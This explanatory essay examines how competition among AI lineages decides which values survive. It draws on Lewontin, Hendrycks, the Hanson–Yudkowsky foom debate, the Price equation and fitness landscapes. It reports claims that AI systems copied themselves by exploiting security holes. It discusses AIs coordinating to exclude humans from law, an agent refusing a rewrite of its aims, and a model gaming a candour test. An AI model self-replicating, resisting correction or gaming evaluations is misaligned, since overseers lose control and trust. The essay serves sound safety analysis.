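# Competition and the survival of values in AI systems

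## What does it mean for competition to decide which values last?

Companies, governments and private users build AI systems in competition with one another. They copy the systems that serve them well, pay for the computing power to run more of them, and abandon the rest. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have given much thought to how a system could acquire good aims and keep them as it changes. Some researchers who draw on evolutionary biology doubt that giving a system lasting good aims is enough. If systems with other aims multiply faster, they will eventually make up nearly all the AI in the world, even if the original system keeps its good aims.

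Suppose two companies each sell an AI sales agent to online shops. Candour agents aim to leave customers with whatever suits them best, and they tell customers when a cheaper item, or no item, would do. Closer agents aim to complete the sale. Both companies test every new version against the one before, and neither agent's aim ever changes. Each line starts with 1,000 running copies. Shops earn a little more with Closer, so its number of copies grows by 30 percent with each release, while Candour's grows by 10 percent. Candour's share of the combined total falls from half to about 16 percent after ten releases and about 3 percent after twenty. The growth rates are made up, but Candour loses share without anyone corrupting it, even though it has nearly seven times as many copies after twenty releases as it had at the start.

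### Values, lineages and fitness

Here, a *value* is what an agent's choices consistently aim at. A single action rarely shows what that aim is, because several aims could produce it. When the best product for the customer is also the easiest to sell, Candour and Closer recommend the same one, and a shop owner who read only that conversation could not tell them apart. Because buyers pay for behaviour, competition affects a value only through the behaviour it produces, and two values that lead to the same behaviour whenever buyers are paying will grow at the same rate.

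A *lineage* is an AI system together with the copies and successors that inherit from it. Its *fitness* is the number of copies or successors it leaves per cycle (a release, say, or a quarter), or the amount of computing power they receive. High fitness does not mean that a system is good. The term also doesn't mean quite what it does for animals, since a program costs almost nothing to copy and the expense lies in running it. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in September 2026. A population of that size can appear or vanish as soon as someone reassigns the hardware.

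*Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants leave more successors than others. *Value drift* is a change in values between a system and its successor. In the example, selection caused all of the change. Drift could have had a similar effect if Candour's makers had made the agent less frank in the twelfth version to please the shops, since customers would then have met much the same pushiness. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, separates the contributions of selection and drift exactly.

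### Lewontin's three conditions

Nothing so far requires biology, as biologists noticed some time ago. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold. A 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, names them variation, heredity and differential fitness, and Lewontin calls them both necessary and sufficient.

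Two features of Lewontin's 1970 statement matter for AI. He named no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. He also denied that selection requires a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. Likewise, selection could have favoured Closer even if it took no customers from Candour.

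Selection can act on things that have no aims, such as RNA. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves in a mixture of chemical ingredients and a copying enzyme. In plain conditions, an ordinary strand and a particular mutant both doubled every minute. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. The mutant had no advantage until the environment changed. A variant's fitness always depends on its environment, so it makes no sense to ask whether honesty, say, is a fit trait for an AI without asking who is paying for what.

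Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI one by one. One condition is variation, since selection could not act if one system did everything. Hendrycks expects many AI agents to spread gradually, and thinks it less likely that a single system will go from incompetence to mastery overnight. The agents would vary because the people who use them want different things. Armies want defence and companies want profit, and one company may instruct its agent not to break the law while a less responsible rival instructs its own not to get caught breaking it.

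Inheritance is easy to find in software. Developers copy systems, adjust earlier versions or imitate competitors. Hendrycks points out that even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Lo and Zhao add distillation, in which developers train a new model to reproduce the outputs of an older one. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the journal PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) also count smaller pieces, including an agent's stored instructions, memories and tools, and the add-on files that specialise a general model.

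All this shows that something passes from one generation of AI to the next, but not that values do. A company that borrows a rival's architecture may get a model with the rival model's skill at arithmetic but none of its scruples. Hendrycks argues for inheritance by listing routes along which information could travel, but doesn't measure how much of an agent's aims they carry. Exact copies do inherit values, since a copy of Closer has the same aims as Closer. Whether values pass through looser kinds of descent is an empirical question. It matters because selection among lineages can only favour a value that successors receive.

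That leaves different rates of propagation. Rana and Singh name training rewards, benchmark scores, user engagement, market performance, and survival or evasion as pressures that could produce them in AI agents. Hendrycks's best illustration comes from web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had the backing of a monopoly, but it grew slow and incompatible with newer websites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. By then Microsoft had moved its effort to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's lineage kept growing inside a competitor's product, so it would be a mistake to judge a lineage's fitness by the success of the firm that started it.

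None of the three conditions requires a desire to reproduce. Lo and Zhao stress that systems whose behaviour happens to cause more copying become more common over successive generations, whether or not they represent copying as a goal.

### Who does the selecting?

A system like Closer passes through several quite different processes, and people have much more say in some than in others, so it is too vague to say only that competition "shapes" AI systems.

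Training comes first. Developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better on some measure. If that measure is completed sales, the model may come to aim at completing sales. Designers have the most direct control over a model's values during training, and mistakes in training a new version make its values drift from those of the previous one.

Then the developer chooses which model to release, as a dog breeder chooses which dogs to breed. A company might train eight candidates, test them all, publish one and delete seven. This choice changes nothing inside the candidates, but later models will descend only from the published one.

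After release, the system's survival depends on whether shops keep subscribing and investors keep funding it, and other developers imitate what sells. On an open network, a program that can copy itself onto new machines could spread without any subscribers.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) names two extremes. In a *breeder scenario*, people decide which AI systems get copied and by what standard. In an *ecosystem scenario*, copying and survival depend on an open environment that nobody directs. The distinction matters because, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues, selection alone does not imply that AI will turn selfish or dangerous. The outcome depends on what the pressures reward and who controls reproduction. Heavy selection by breeders produced docile sheep, for example.

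An ordinary market fits neither term very well. People choose to buy each copy of Closer, so in one sense they are breeding it. But none of them sets the standard for the whole population, and a shop owner who wants slightly better sales figures is not choosing to fill the world with pushy machines. Much of the disagreement about competition and values concerns this middle case.

The worry remains even if humans keep firm control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because people can evaluate complex AI systems only by how they behave under test, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a practical problem for the people choosing which systems to breed, since a system's behaviour may not reveal its values. Müller and colleagues also cite reports that existing systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, exploiting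 security holes to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities but think the abilities could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, whose commentary prompted the reply, thinks they overstate how close that scenario is. Lo and Zhao observe that people still have considerable influence over which systems developers deploy, fund and replicate.

### Keeping one's own goals

The makers of Candour kept its values steady by testing it, but an advanced agent might keep its own values steady. An agent has *reflective stability* if it chooses to keep its present goals when it can rewrite itself or build a successor.

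Suppose an agent schedules hospital appointments and aims to shorten patients' waits. An engineer offers it a rewrite that would double its speed but also change its aim to cutting the hospital's costs. The agent judges the offer by its current aim. It expects that the rewritten agent would let patients wait longer wherever that saved money, so it declines. It would accept a rewrite that only made it faster.

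Proving that an agent has this property is much harder than describing it, and a small formal literature on "tiling agents" (agents that approve successors of their own kind) addresses the difficulty. To approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as itself, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, which amounts to proving that its own system of reasoning is reliable. Theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent formal system of sufficient strength can prove this about itself in general, so the straightforward proof works only for a successor whose system is weaker.

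Suppose someone solved the problem completely, so that all Candour agents and all Closer agents could have reflective stability. A Candour agent would then refuse to be rewritten as a Closer agent, because customers would be worse served. Its lineage would still grow at 10 percent.

### One power or many

Whether that slower growth matters depends on whether anyone can intervene. In a *multipolar* world, many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain.

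Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than "world government". A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers reward one another for doing so. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could also contain many different agents with their own goals. It would be able to solve coordination problems, including the one discussed here, and Bostrom gives the example of a singleton averting a bad evolutionary path by deliberately changing which traits bring success. It could, for instance, tax Closer until Candour grew faster. Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

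### An old worry, and two answers to it

People began to think about machines in these terms almost as soon as Darwin had published. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch under the name Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also saw a limit to human control: machines depended on people for the continuance of their kind, but only until their "reproductive organs" developed further, and people had every interest in developing them. (His recommendation was to destroy all machines at once.)

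More than a century later, Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought people would at first redesign these organisms for commercial purposes, much as they revise the blueprints of cars, and that control over the design might later pass to the organisms. Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to push the process along.

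Hendrycks illustrates the current dispute with two fictional stories. In one, a laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI. Its researchers are trustworthy and have thought hard about how to make AI serve human wellbeing. They sell the system at a price low enough that others see little point in building their own, and their intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. In the other, many firms adapt many agents to their own purposes. Firms that watch their agents closely or hold them to strict rules lose ground to firms that don't. Generations of AI grow shorter, and before long the designers' original intentions hardly matter. Hendrycks considers the OpenMind story highly improbable.

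The OpenMind story rests on the claim that designers' goals persist if designers preserve them well. On this view, the important work lies in training, testing, and eventually reflective stability. But the story's happy ending also depends on OpenMind's pricing, which leaves it without serious rivals. In a world with rivals, the claim also requires either that a line of AI systems with well-preserved values can grow about as fast as the others, or that someone can control what people copy.

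The rival claim is that competition overrides designers' goals in a multipolar world. On this view, the values with the highest fitness prevail, and careful preservation determines only the values of the smaller lineages. This holds only if differences in values have a lasting effect on growth, successors inherit values along with capabilities, and nobody is both able and willing to change which values competition favours. Hendrycks makes the further claim that the winning values will be selfish, but competition does not inherently favour agents like Closer. If shoppers learned to recognise the two agents and chose the shops that used Candour, Candour would have the advantage instead.

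## Why does Robin Hanson expect a competing economy to shape future values?

Hendrycks thinks the OpenMind story is unlikely because he expects many AI agents to develop side by side. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had come to expect something similar years earlier from the history of economic growth. He thinks AI will come from many competing sources, as most technology has, and that nobody will be able to determine what later generations of AI want.

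Hanson worked out much of this while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky expected one project to pull so far ahead that its AI's goals would govern the future. The two debated on a shared blog in late 2008, and MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented risk and would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

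### Many small gains

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart had the key insights long before others, but Hanson argues that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users.

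Hanson applies the same reasoning to minds. He separates a mind's architecture, or basic design, from its content, which is the many facts, routines and strategies it has picked up. He thinks a mind's abilities depend mostly on its content. He compares this to New York, which is badly laid out in many ways but which few people would leave for a better planned city with nobody in it.

His evidence comes from research on innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he mentions a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Progress was uneven, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. In 2018 he proposed a test for AI in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Scientific papers' citation counts, divided by their field's average, follow nearly the same distribution in most fields.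 If machine learning advances in unusually big lumps, he argued, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations.

The test has a weakness, which Hanson partly conceded in a note he added to the post. Researchers may cite the best paper in a field heavily because it is the best, no matter how far ahead of the second best it is. Citation patterns would then look similar across fields even if some fields progressed through a few large advances.

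A reader of the post raised a more basic problem, which is that progress can consist of small steps and still deliver a new ability all at once. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them alone produced any explosion, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. If AI has a threshold like that, Hanson's evidence about the size of innovations won't reveal it.

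### What earlier growth spurts did

Hanson also argues from who gained when growth sped up in the past. He counts three times in the past few million years when growth rates rose greatly, suddenly and permanently: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. After humans arrived, at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive now. The gains from farming were less concentrated because locals learned to farm in time to survive, and invading farmers supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population in the places Hanson looked at. Western Europe, which industrialised first, had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thinks their descendants are unlikely to make up more than half of humanity today.

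Hanson gives several reasons for the trend. Populations now double within fewer generations, which leaves a pioneer less time to displace others. Regions also depend on one another more, so Britain's early start enriched its neighbours too. The reason that matters most for AI is that people have become better at sharing information. When groups can learn from each other, a good idea can spread without its inventors' descendants replacing everyone else. Likewise, a useful technique could pass between AI lineages that keep different aims.

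In 2008 Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be *emulations*, software copies of scanned human brains. He guessed that the leading project would be at most a year or so ahead of its rivals. He thought it would start selling its product because the revenue would be irresistible, and that its owners might make trillions without ruling anyone.

Hanson calls this history a weak guide in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), and it is, because it contains only three cases. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can choose a favourite set of past events and declare AI the next one. He preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, after which one lineage took nearly everything. Hanson's list also includes the arrival of humans, the only one of his cases in which a new kind of mind appeared. Readers who think AI resembles that event more than it resembles the steam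 engine will get little comfort from the trend.

Hanson has also misjudged timing because he trusts slow accumulation. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much too long given the progress since. But he could be wrong about how far away it is and still be right that progress spreads.

### Values that keep changing

In *Two Visions of Heritage*, a December 2008 post, Hanson argued that people inherit a stock of innovations in bodies, minds, farms and factories, which competition has built up over time. This stock includes values as well as know-how, and he expects values to keep changing as it grows. He gave the example of emulations that would be only mildly upset at dying, since many recent copies of themselves would live on. He understood that attitude and did not think it terrible.

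Yudkowsky asked what Hanson expected to be good about a future in which almost nobody valued what he valued. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky wrote, people should accept almost any risk to prevent it. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be. That is a fair reply, but anyone deciding what to do still needs an answer to Yudkowsky's question.

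By 2018 Hanson had turned the prediction into a criticism of AI safety research. Designing a system whose values won't drift could stop drift worldwide if that system dominates. If many systems have similar abilities, somebody would also have to govern all the others, which Hanson called "a tall order anytime soon". In the earlier example, making Candour's aims permanent would do nothing about Closer.

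Competition can shape values without AI. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a record of a discussion about changing values, one participant explains that people once had the values of foragers and then, under new pressures, acquired those of farmers. As wealth eased those pressures, people partly returned to forager values. They still act like farmers at work, where they accept hierarchy and obedience, and more like foragers at home. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson describes the wish to restrain competition to keep shared values stable as itself a forager attitude that wealth and peace allow people to indulge.

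His recent essays are gloomier. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* traces the change and quotes him as no longer able to stay loyal to his own culture. Hanson now worries about what he calls cultural drift, by which he means that cultures change their norms quickly while too little selection weeds out the harmful changes. In an interview for The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust. So he has come to fear too little competition among human cultures, while many AI researchers fear too much among machines. (He also expects competition to favour agents that plan for the very long term.)

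The natural objection is that AI would change values faster and further than human history has. One commentator in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* grants that people cannot guarantee their values will survive in a future human civilisation either, but argues that AI makes the problem urgent because all change becomes much faster. In the sales agent example, Candour lost most of its share within ten releases, which takes less than two years with a release every two months. Ten human generations take about 250 years. Values could also change further with AI. Human children have human bodies and need adults to raise them, which probably limits how strange their values can become, but a program need not have any similar limit.

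Someone who shares Hanson's outlook could measure drift in values per generation, or per doubling of the economy, and say that AI only makes the same change happen sooner. But people living through the change experience it in years. They would have to live with the results, and would have much less time to correct a change they disliked.

### Law in place of shared values

Hanson advises people to worry less about what AIs want. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that people should choose robots the way they would choose a new country if they had to move. Most would look for a place where others valued their skills, goods were cheap, and they didn't have to fear theft or violence. Few would choose by studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. In his view, while robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding partners. Once robots are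 far more capable, people will be like retirees living abroad on their savings, and will mainly need robots to respect their property.

In 2008 Hanson wrote that future societies would refuse to enforce rules that gave nearly all income to a few "ancients" like us. They would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny fraction of a vast economy would then keep the ancients comfortable.

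Hanson applies the same idea to generations. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed, as an ideal, that people build AI systems that have provably benign values and provably build only successors that share them. Hanson replied in *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this is easier and safer than the strict control that such a proof would need, and he sees many successful precedents.

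The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a related argument in an AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He argues that the current treatment of AI systems as mere property probably makes catastrophe more likely. He would let sufficiently capable systems make contracts, hold property and sue over unreasonable interference. This would give AIs a stake in the law, which Hanson's retirees need their neighbours to have.

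A reader of Hanson's 2009 post noticed that an AI that reliably obeys the law already has a value somebody gave it. If engineers can instil that value, they could presumably instil others. Hanson could answer that police and courts enforce the law, so people need not rely on an agent's goodwill. That answer works as long as someone can enforce the law against the AIs.

Yudkowsky doubted this. He feared AI growth even if it was spread over many systems, because he thought the AIs could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. For instance, they could inspect one another's source code and so make promises that humans could neither make nor check. Hanson thinks economists understand well how selfish agents cooperate, and he has called it quite implausible that advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system to escape competition. He is more plausible than Yudkowsky about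 a complete merger, but AIs that kept competing could still agree to stop honouring human property, much as rival colonial powers recognised one another's claims to other people's land.

In an interview published by Wilbin, one speaker worries that people would produce nothing of value in a vastly larger economy run by machines, and would resemble a powerless head of state. The speaker grants that keeping humans alive would be cheap and that machines might respect their property anyway. But the retirees in Hanson's comparison have always had younger workers who have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to retire one day, and AIs wouldn't have that reason.

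### Could one project escape?

Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson was that a single AI might outgrow its competitors before competition could affect its values. He distinguishes an optimiser from what it produces. Natural selection produced cats and human brains produced science, but cats did not redesign natural selection, and the brain went on working much as before. An AI that understood its own design, however, could improve its own ability to optimise.

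Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain why Engelbart's team had never taken off. Suppose a team improves a tool by 50 percent. If the tool accounts for 5 percent of the team's performance, the team gains only 2.5 percent, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team gains 25 percent. Engelbart could speed up copying and pasting, but he couldn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good ideas. More generally, suppose each gain makes possible another gain *k* times as large. When *k* is below 1, a first gain *g* adds up to *g*/(1 − *k*) and then progress stalls. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the second case "foom", and he expected an AI to move from the first case to the second as its share of its own improvement grew.

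He also thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build the AI, and its values would drift as it improved itself haphazardly. Eventually it would be able to guarantee that further changes preserved its goals, and from then on its values would be frozen. This reflective stability would come only after the drift had damaged its values, and no rival would be left whose growth could matter.

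Hanson objected that the economy already contains many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth. He argued that a model with two factors and no diminishing returns can predict almost anything. He also pointed out that if the process took two years and became visible after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but had been done before. His argument did not need a takeoff within a week, although *Foom & Doom 1*, a later account of his position, describes one that takes days, weeks or perhaps months and needs very little computing power.

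Hanson also argues that competition keeps even very capable things in check. Large organisations are in a sense superintelligent compared with any one person, he says, and rivalry between them keeps them tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the comparison up to a point but replies that AIs will be much more intelligent than organisations. Organisations also consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders, so they are a poor test of whether competition can restrain agents with no people inside them. Hanson does not altogether dismiss foom, the possibility that an AI rapidly becomes powerful. In 2023 he proposed liability rules for this risk, and Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023) records a first reaction that such rules would come close to banning advanced AI.

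### How concentrated has AI progress been?

Recent evidence fits Hanson's claim that know-how leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published both its model R1 and the method used to train it. R1 scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The lead also changes hands. OpenAI's GPT-5 led Epoch's combined index of benchmarks after its release in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November.

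DeepSeek's work also counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, so that each would do better to learn everything afresh. That would help a single system stay ahead. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at reasoning. But all these models share the same broad architecture, so an AI of a quite different design might still keep its advantage.

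Hanson's picture matches the number of competitors less well. He expected change to spread across the world, but a handful of companies build nearly all the strongest models because few others can pay for the computing power. The market is still multipolar, though closer to an oligopoly than to the broad economy of his examples, and so few companies could conceivably agree to slow down. The lags also describe only released models, and a laboratory might keep a much stronger one for its own use.

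These figures are little evidence about foom itself, because the curve is flat below Yudkowsky's threshold, and he and Hanson would both expect years of close competition before it. Evidence about the threshold has to come from inside the laboratories. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made one computation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Engelbart had the same problem, a large improvement to a small part of the whole. Laboratories have since given AI systems a much bigger role in their research, so the 1 percent is no guide to the effect today. OpenAI's use of ten thousand agents on a single mathematics problem in September 2026 gives some idea of how much labour one company can now direct at improving its own models.

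If that labour speeds up research everywhere, rivals may stay level with one another. If it helps the leader most, a short lag will matter more than it used to. At four times the old pace, a company three months behind lacks what would once have been a year's progress. Hanson's view could still hold as long as the others kept catching up. It would be hard to defend if one laboratory's lead grew with each release and rivals with similar hardware could no longer copy what it had done.

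## How can a population's values change if no agent changes its own?

In the sales agent example, Candour lost nearly all its share although its aim never changed. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how much of such a loss comes from competition between lineages and how much from systems differing from their predecessors.

### The Price equation

A score *z* can represent a measurable trait of the systems in a population of AI lineages. For example, *z* could be 1 if a system holds the value its designers intended and 0 if it doesn't. The population's average score is then the share of systems that hold the value.

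Lineage *i* has a share *q*ᵢ of the population now, and its successors have a share *q*ᵢ′ one cycle later. The lineage's relative fitness is *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ, the factor by which its share changes. A lineage that grows as fast as the whole population has a relative fitness of 1. The average relative fitness, weighted by current share, is always 1 because the shares in each cycle add up to 1.

Suppose the successors of lineage *i* have an average score of *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ, so that Δ*z*ᵢ is the drift from parent to successor. The new population average is the sum of *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) over all lineages. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

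Δ*z̄* = (Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ) + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

Because the average relative fitness is 1, the part in brackets equals the covariance of *w* and *z*, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Writing E for an average weighted by share, we get the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the *selection term*. It is negative if systems with the designers' value grow more slowly than the rest, and zero if the value makes no difference to growth. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the *transmission term*, the average drift between systems and their successors, weighted toward lineages that leave more successors. If every system passes on its values perfectly, every Δ*z* is zero, and so is the transmission term. The selection term doesn't contain Δ*z*, so perfect copying doesn't affect it.

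The derivation uses only definitions, as Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear*. The equation therefore holds for any population whose successors can be traced to parents, but it makes no prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is what a child learning the game needs to know. For anyone trying to protect a value, the equation shows that a population can lose it if the agents holding it leave fewer successors than others do, or if successors don't fully inherit it.

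### From 99 percent to half

Suppose lineages with the designers' values make up 99 percent of all running systems, and their numbers multiply by 1.5 each cycle. The other 1 percent have different values and multiply by 1.6. Every system copies its values perfectly. The average growth factor is 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 1.6 = 1.501. With a yes-or-no score, the covariance is the share with the value, times the share without it, times the difference in relative fitness:

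0.99 × 0.01 × (1.5 − 1.6)/1.501 ≈ −0.00066

The share of systems with the designers' values falls by about 0.07 percentage points in the first cycle, which hardly anyone would notice. Selection has little effect at first because nearly all the systems are alike. Its effect grows as systems with other values become more common, and by the time the two groups are equal in size, the designers' values are losing about 1.6 points per cycle.

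The ratio between the groups starts at 99 to 1 and is multiplied by 1.5/1.6 each cycle. The groups are equal in size after *t* cycles, where (1.6/1.5)^*t* = 99, so *t* ≈ 71. After another 71 cycles, about 1 percent of agents have the designers' values. The first 71 cycles take about twelve years with a release every two months, or about sixteen months with a release every week.

No lineage is likely to grow by half 71 times in a row, since that would multiply its size by about three trillion. But the shares depend only on the ratio of the two growth factors, so they would follow the same path if limited hardware kept the total number of systems constant.

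Now suppose that copying is imperfect. In each cycle, 1 percent of the successors of systems with the designers' values lose those values and then grow by a factor of 1.6 per cycle, like the rest. The selection term in the first cycle is still −0.00066, but the transmission term is now 0.99 × (1.5/1.501) × (−0.01) ≈ −0.0099, fifteen times as large. Someone who measured both terms after the first cycle could reasonably conclude that copying errors were almost the whole problem.

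Copying errors remove about 1 percent of the designers' share each cycle, while the loss from selection increases as the other group grows. The two losses are equal when the designers' share has fallen to 85 percent, between the tenth and eleventh cycles, and after that selection causes the larger loss. The groups are equal in size after about 28 cycles. Copying errors alone, with both groups growing at the same rate, would take about 68 cycles to reach that point, and selection alone would take 71. The two together are much faster because every copying error adds a member to the faster-growing group.

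Perfect copying therefore delays the halfway point from cycle 28 to cycle 71, but the designers' values still end up rare. The delay may be very valuable if people use the time to change what makes systems multiply.

Copying matters more when growth favours the designers. If the growth factors are swapped, so that the designers' lineages multiply by 1.6 and the others by 1.5, and the 1 percent loss stays the same, the designers' share settles at 84 percent. At that point, selection adds as much each cycle as copying errors take away. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats this kind of balance as a general feature of evolution. If the loss rose above 6.25 percent per cycle, the part of the designers' lineages that kept the value would multiply by less than 1.5, and the value would disappear even though it helped the systems that held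 it. Perfect copying, however, can't save a value whose holders keep growing more slowly than the others.

### Selection for a trait that is disappearing

Because the two terms add, a trait can decline even while selection favours it. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulates 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation, and Nettle tracks how unpredictable the songs are. In the first run, learners prefer teachers with simple songs and copy them accurately. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they prefer virtuosos with complicated songs, but forgetting removes more complexity than this preference adds. Songs become simpler in all three runs, and the three curves look almost identical.

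If AI sales agents became pushier every year, the trend alone would not show whether shops were choosing pushy agents or developers were accidentally training candour out of them. Each new version could become less candid even if customers preferred candid agents.

Nettle also describes experiments in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Every version has exactly one successor, so selection cannot act. Yet within a few retellings the story often bears little relation to the original, and it changes in consistent directions. A developer who trains each model on the previous model's outputs creates a similar chain.

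The selection and transmission terms call for different remedies. A company could calculate both after every release if it recorded which model descended from which, how much computing power each received, and how each scored on the same test of candour. If transmission accounts for a decline in candour, better training and testing should help. If selection accounts for it, the company has to change what its customers pay for or find another way to support the candid versions.

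This accounting has limits. Nettle points out that fitness has no clear meaning if influence runs in both directions or if a descendant has too many ancestors to count. A model trained on text from dozens of other models, for example, has no obvious parent. Also, a model that had learned to recognise the test of candour would appear to have kept the value even if it had not.

### Fisher's theorem and survival of the flattest

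The score *z* can be anything, including fitness itself. If we replace *z* with each system's growth factor *f* and assume perfect copying, the selection term becomes the variance of *f* divided by the average of *f*. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. It rises until only the fastest-growing variants in the original population remain. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930.

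In the example with perfect copying, average growth rises from 1.501 to 1.50107 in the first cycle and eventually approaches 1.6. The population improves in every cycle by Fisher's measure, while the designers' values almost disappear.

The guarantee fails when successors differ from their parents, because the transmission term can then lower average fitness by more than selection raises it. Frequent mutation has this effect because most mutations in living things are harmful, and it can also change which variant wins.

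Harris (2026), a neuroscientist at University College London, sets out the standard case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Imagine all possible designs spread over a landscape whose height at each point is the growth factor of that design. On a tall, narrow peak, small random changes push many offspring off the edge. On a lower, broader hill, offspring wander but mostly stay on high ground. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak, the long-run growth factor of the population living on it is

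*f*max × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2)

Here *f*max is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of features that can vary, and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. Suppose two features can vary. A peak of height 1.6 with ν = 0.1 supports long-run growth of only 1.17, so it loses to a broader peak of height 1.5 with ν = 0.01, which supports 1.36. If the variance of the mutations were a hundred times smaller, the tall peak would win, with growth of 1.55 against 1.49.

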